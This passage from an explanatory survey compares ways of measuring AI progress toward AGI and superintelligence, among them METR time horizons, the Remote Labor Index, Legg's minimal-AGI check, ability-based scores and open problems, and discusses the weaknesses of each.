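Here $t$ is the task's human time, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a two-hour horizon and $\beta$ is 0.6, it should succeed on 77% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, so the horizon depends greatly on the reliability a user needs.

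GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's older set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so an update on November 20, 2026, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year.

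The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from about 17 to 92 hours. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon is also twice as long, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time too. For example, METR may have hired stronger people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

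A constant doubling time may also hide changes in the pace of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

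A week of work on METR's tasks also differs from a week in an ordinary job. METR gives people and models complete instructions, and neither knows the project beforehand, so the human times are closer to what a new employee or freelancer would take than someone who already knows the code. The tasks also have clear goals that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and less definite standards.

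METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers did not consider any of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers have found it easier to train models on code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so a long time horizon on those tasks may be weak evidence of how well models do work that requires judgment.

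### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) came closer to Nilsson's idea by using projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The 240 projects include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis, and half took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good from a client's point of view.

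The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, the best result rose from 6 successes to about 99 in just over a year. Practice on a puzzle format can't easily explain this increase, because the projects differ so much and people judge the finished work.

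The index covers only work that someone can do remotely and deliver as files, so the result does not mean that AI can do 41% of jobs. The index excludes the dishwashers and roofer's helpers on Nilsson's list, as well as projects that require teamwork or continual contact with a client. Mollick (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calling Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that they can do on a computer, but noting that computer work is only one task among many in most jobs.

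### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff regularly do, such as planning research and designing graphics. The models had to find background information and use several tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task.

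The models did get much of each task right. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when graded by hand. Two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects a contractor to. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

These results look much worse than Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, but the two tests cover different kinds of work. A freelancer usually receives a complete brief, while an employee is expected to know what colleagues need and what the organisation has done before. Epoch's zero also illustrates Goertzel and Wigmore's problem. If work is acceptable only when every important part is right, a model can improve for a long time before it completes a task. Reporting partial grades as well makes that improvement visible.

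### How high scores can fail to help at work

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's general index of benchmark results, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark results can differ from performance on real work. Developers often design benchmarks to separate new models from older ones, so a high score may not mean that a model matches a person. Most benchmarks also include only tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, companies sometimes train models for a particular benchmark.

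A model's usefulness also depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, and a model produces acceptable work 41% of the time. If checking takes one hour, the expected time is 1 + 0.59 × 10 = 6.9 hours, because the person has to redo the failures. If checking takes five hours, the expected time is 10.9 hours, which is longer than doing the project without the model, even though the model's score is still 41%.

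Automatic checking would reduce this cost only if the checker could recognise good work. In Epoch's study, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

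## Scales that run from human level to superintelligence

Tests of paid work compare a machine with the people who do a particular job, but they do not place it on a scale that continues to superintelligence. Legg and Hutter had hoped their formula would provide such a scale, but by 2023 Legg was judging progress instead by tasks that people do.

### From one formula to many tasks

In the October 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel asked Legg how to measure progress towards AGI concretely. Legg found the question hard because generality is harder to test for than one specific ability. He defined AGI as a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. To check whether a machine meets this definition, testers would need a wide range of tasks and data on how well people do each one.

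Patel suggested finishing *Minecraft* or scoring 100% on a well-known benchmark as evidence of AGI, but no single result would have convinced Legg. The machine had to do many different things without "a gap". Nobody can list every cognitive task, so Legg wanted the testing to end with people deliberately looking for something that humans can typically do and the machine can't. If they tried hard and found nothing, he would accept that the machine was probably AGI.

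Legg gave two examples of what the benchmarks of 2023 left out, episodic memory and the understanding of streaming video. Episodic memory lets a person hear something once and recall it the next day. A language model had its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and its weights, which change slowly during training. He thought it had nothing in between.

Legg said he changed his approach because the original theory had not settled which reference machine to use. Since someone has to choose the machine anyway, he thought it most natural to emphasise the kinds of environment people live in. Like Hibbard's similar 2008 proposal, this gives up the aim of a measure that is not centred on humans.

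### The levels of AGI

Legg also co-wrote "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which places AGI and superintelligence on one grid by rating systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a tester would compare a system's written English only with that of literate, fluent people. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard.

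| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
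| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

The scale rates a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so an Emerging AGI can do some tasks at a higher level. Legg's own definition of AGI corresponds to level 2. The scale does not require physical skills, and it rates what a system can do in a test, whether or not it is in practical use.

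Morris and colleagues did not choose the test tasks, and they hesitated to set the share a system must pass, saying only that it would be very high but probably below 100%. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks, so a system could drop a level without getting any worse.

The percentiles also depend on who counts as skilled. The median person who knows the rules of chess is a much weaker player than the median member of a chess club. A tester who compared a program with club members instead of with everyone who knows the rules could rate it a level or more lower.

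Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the systems of 2024 had reached only Emerging AGI on this scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also objected that Morris and colleagues allow only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. They proposed five degrees, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. The objection is fair, because the original grid has no obvious place for a system that reaches expert level on a third of all cognitive tasks.

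### Minimal AGI, full AGI and the check for gaps

In December 2025, Legg described a simpler scale in a podcast interview, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). It has three points:

- Minimal AGI can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do.
- Full AGI can do everything that human cognition can achieve, including inventing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies.
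- Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is as general as AGI but far more capable than people can ever be.

Legg put the lowest point of the scale at typical human ability because we regard people as generally intelligent, and many would fail a harder standard. He was less satisfied with the highest point because he had tried several times to define superintelligence, and every definition had significant problems.

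Legg's check for minimal AGI has two stages. The system first takes perhaps thousands of tasks for which testers know typical human performance, and it must at least match that performance on all of them. A team then spends a month or more looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't, and may examine the system's inner workings. If the team finds none, Legg would call the system a minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

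The first stage would be too strict if one wrong answer counted as a failure. Someone who has a 99.9% chance of getting each of 1,000 easy tasks right has only a 37% chance of getting them all right. Testers would have to repeat each kind of task and compare success rates.

Like the Turing test, the check is pass or fail, so it does not measure progress. Recording how long the team takes to find a failure would help, because a system that first fails after three weeks presumably has fewer gaps than one that fails within an hour.

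Legg thought the models of late 2025 could use about 150 languages but were poor at learning new skills over a long period, which people do when they start a new job. He also thought they had trouble reasoning about pictures. If a picture showed a large car in the distance and a small one nearby, a model might not work out which was actually bigger.

Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after it, The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. By November 25, 2026, he had raised the chance above 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

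### Ten abilities from psychology

Legg's battery still needs a list of tasks, and psychologists have spent a century organising tests of human ability. Their most widely used framework, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, sorts cognition into broad abilities according to which test scores tend to rise and fall together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and uses the theory to turn that informal definition into a score.

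They chose ten abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so a score of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
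| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zero for storing memories means that neither model could reliably retain new information, such as the gist of a story or a user's corrections, and use it later. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this gap by giving models very long context windows, which take a lot of computation and still fail on work that builds up over weeks. Web search also hides models' unreliable recall of facts. A tester who looked only at finished work could mistake these workarounds for the missing abilities.

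Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed in 2003 that machines take all established human tests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so testers can use new questions and a developer gains less from preparing for old ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* identifies another safeguard in the definition, which is that psychological theory fixed the ten areas in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the ones where a favoured system does badly. But the paper also points out that covering many areas is different from coping with new conditions.

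As with IQ tests, a language model's score on a few memory tasks is weaker evidence about its memory in general than a person's score would be.

The scale stops at 100, which is its main problem for tracking superintelligence. A system that is as good at mathematics as a well-educated adult gets 10 points, and so does one that is better than every mathematician. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately but give no score for it.

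### When strengths make up for weaknesses

Adding the points together lets a strength make up for a weakness. GPT-5 gets 57 points although one of its scores is zero. If the tester averages the scores, GPT-5 beats a hypothetical rival that gets 4 out of 10 on every ability, by 57 to 40. The rival wins by 40 to 0 if the tester judges each system by its weakest ability.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, connects these two rules with a formula:

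$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \cdots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on are a system's percentage scores on $n$ abilities, and $p$ controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. When $p$ is 1, the formula is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores matter more. When $p$ is 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and it approaches the lowest score as $p$ goes to negative infinity.

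The last column of this table shows GPT-5's results if its score for storing memories rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed.

| Rule | GPT-5 | Even rival | GPT-5 with some storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($p = 1$) | 57 | 40 | 60 |
| Geometric mean ($p = 0$) | 0 | 40 | 54 |
| Weakest ability | 0 | 40 | 30 |

The same improvement adds 3 points to the average and 54 to the geometric mean. Fourati averages the results for all values of $p$ between −1 and 1 to avoid choosing a single rule. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

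These figures depend on how one treats a zero. Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero, and gets 16% for GPT-5. Replacing it with 1% instead would give about 39%. The choice of replacement can therefore more than double the score, even though no memory test can distinguish such small amounts of ability.

Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results of 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, while the ordinary average is far higher. This is weak support, because the leading models have since nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2, and mastering one kind of puzzle does not show that a model's abilities are balanced.

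The right rule for combining the scores depends on how tasks use the ten abilities. If every useful task needed all of them, a system would be only as good as its weakest ability, much as Goertzel and Wigmore supposed. The average would be a fair summary if each task needed only one. Real work falls somewhere in between, since language models have proved useful despite their poor memories.

Weaknesses matter more as the standard approaches "virtually all" tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warned that a system could reach a total score of 90 on their scale and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

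### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg and Morris, divides cognition into ten faculties and gives no total score. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

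The procedure has three stages:

1. Give the system private tests of every faculty, in varied formats and at varied levels of difficulty. An independent organisation should check the tests and the results.
2. Give the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

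The rule about tools addresses a problem with testing a whole product instead of a bare model. If a system can search the web during a history test, the test measures searching instead of memory. Giving people the same access at least makes the comparison fair.

Burnell and colleagues drew profiles for three imaginary systems but published none for a real one. They found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests in other areas are public, so the answers may be in a model's training data.

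According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties would match at least half of the people in the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet this standard. Because people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, the actual share is larger, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one.

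The top of the scale is more lenient than it sounds. Far fewer than one adult in 100 is a mathematician, so a system could outperform 99% of the sample at mathematics and still be worse than every mathematician. "Levels of AGI" would compare the same system with people who have the skill, and might rate it only Competent. The 99th percentile therefore means different things in the two papers, although Legg and Morris worked on both.

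### Superintelligence on a continuum

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses the formula for universal intelligence to describe a continuum from human-level AGI through superintelligence to AIXI, the theoretical upper bound. Legg had earlier used the formula as a basis for a test, but this report doesn't calculate any system's score.

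They also set no exact thresholds. Their report is about how AI might develop after AGI, so they need only a rough description of each stage and a large gap between them. They use "AGI" to mean a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" to mean one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

To make the second description more concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably do better in a tenth of the time or less. A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, while the ASI would have at most one year.

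The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, the standard would keep rising, because people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

Genewein and colleagues also considered defining a system as superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference. This definition would avoid fixing a date for the technology. They rejected it partly because readers might conclude that people had become obsolete, even though people would still have to decide which results were useful to them.

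Their standard is much higher than the one in "Levels of AGI", which requires a system to outperform every individual. A machine slightly better than the best person at each task would be superintelligent on the older scale but might fall short on the newer one, because thousands of people working together can do things no individual can, such as designing an airliner.

How systems rank on this continuum still depends on the choice of reference machine, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this choice may matter in practice. They also expect real systems to be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, which a single position on the continuum would not show.

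Placing AIXI at the top of the scale also requires care, because AIXI is a method of learning, whereas a finished language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Genewein and colleagues say the fair comparison is between AIXI and the model's design and training procedure, or between the finished model and a version of AIXI that has received the same training data.

### Where human comparisons run out

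Every scale based on human performance becomes less informative near the top. If a system outperforms all 1,000 people in a sample, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.3% of the population would beat it. In a country of 100 million, up to 300,000 people might still do so. Burnell and colleagues mention this problem as a reason not to use the best score in the sample as the standard.

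Testing champions would help in chess, where ratings identify the best players, but few abilities have a worldwide ranking. Once a machine beats the champions, human scores cannot show whether the next machine is slightly or vastly better. METR's time horizons have a similar limit, because a task no person can finish has no human completion time.

Grading also gets harder when a machine is more capable than the people judging it. They may miss its mistakes, as a teacher who can't solve a problem may miss a mistake in a student's solution. In some fields, testers can avoid relying on a judge's ability because a program can check a formal proof, an experiment can confirm a prediction, or two systems can compete in a game.

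The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much automated checking can help. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. That is too much mathematics for anyone to grade by reading, but people only had to make sure that the formal statement at the end was the Riemann hypothesis.

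Advice on running a country or an argument in ethics has no such check. Experts can say which of two answers they prefer, but they may prefer the more persuasive one. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids this problem because each environment produces its own rewards, as does the 2026 C-test by building each question from a known rule. Both methods limit the tester to tasks that a program can score.

A third problem is saturation, which occurs when the leading systems score so high on a benchmark that it becomes nearly useless for comparing them. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics. When Tier 4 was new, in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*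 (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Near a test's maximum score, even a large difference in reliability is hard to detect. On a test of 50 problems, a system that solves 98% of such problems would get 49 right on average, and one that solves 99.5% would get 49.75. The second makes a quarter as many mistakes, but their average scores differ by less than one problem, a gap that could easily be due to luck.

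Harder problems can postpone saturation, but the people who write a benchmark need to know the answers, so Tier 4 could contain only problems that some mathematician had solved. A nearly perfect score shows that one system can match specialists from many fields on their own problems, which no single mathematician could do, but it can't show whether the system could solve much harder ones.

### Open problems as a yardstick

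Testing models on unsolved problems removes this ceiling. A model can't have memorised the solution, and if it finds one, it has done something no person had managed. These problems also roughly substitute for the 20,000 experts no tester could hire, because researchers across whole fields have already worked for decades on some of them.

AI has recently solved many of them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November 2026 in which AI systems helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and separate major classes in algebraic complexity, the study of how many arithmetic operations a calculation needs. They also solved a series of conjectures in combinatorics, some with a system that a 16-year-old ran from a laptop. Genewein and colleagues list other results, including one on the equations of fluid flow and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis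 conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest evidence among these, because generations of leading mathematicians had tried to find one. On that one task, an AI and a mathematician together did what the whole field had not done in 167 years. The result is a less clear measure of the AI alone, because Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude's approach. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* does, however, quote him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". VentureBeat likewise writes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

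Such results are hard to turn into a score. A count of solved problems gives a famous conjecture the same weight as one that only three people ever tried. Weighting each problem by the number of experts who worked on it would be better, but that number is hard to establish, and experts can fail to solve a problem because it needs a single unusual idea.

A count of solved problems also means little without the number attempted, since solving 20 out of 25 is very different from solving 20 out of 2,000. Companies have more reason to announce successes than failures. Testers also cannot reuse a solved problem on the next generation of models, which may have learned the published solution in training. They could avoid some of these difficulties by publishing a list of problems in advance, giving several systems the same amount of computing and no human help, and reporting every attempt.

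A perfect score on such a list would cover only one kind of work, and Epoch AI's tests using its own work showed that performance on other kinds can lag far behind. Superintelligence requires surpassing the best humans at almost everything, while solved problems can establish only that AI has surpassed them at something.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, has proposed testing whether a system can reproduce a great discovery. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), testers would train the system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis meant this as a test of AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

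The test has a clear advantage over open problems because physicists already know what a correct theory looks like. The system would also have to decide for itself that the existing account of gravity was inadequate and find a better one, rather than just answer a question that somebody else had posed precisely.

Testers could give partial credit. Astronomers in 1911 already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, so a system could try to explain the difference. Einstein calculated that year that the sun should bend starlight by about 0.8 seconds of arc, and the finished theory doubled that figure. A system that got the larger value would have made real progress, even if its equations were incomplete.

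Carrying out the test would be much harder than grading it. Developers train modern language models on far more text than survives from before 1912, so a system that failed might simply have had too little to learn from. Even if a system succeeded, a later edition with the wrong date could have given away the answer, and so could the wording of the task. For example, asking for a theory in which gravity bends space would supply Einstein's main idea.

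One discovery is also a very small sample. Testers could repeat the procedure with other dates and discoveries, but they would have to train a new model for each cut-off date.

Inventing general relativity is too hard a test for minimal AGI on Legg's scale, since a typical person could not have done it. It is better suited to full AGI, which has to match exceptional people as well as ordinary ones. A system could pass without being superintelligent, because a human made this discovery.
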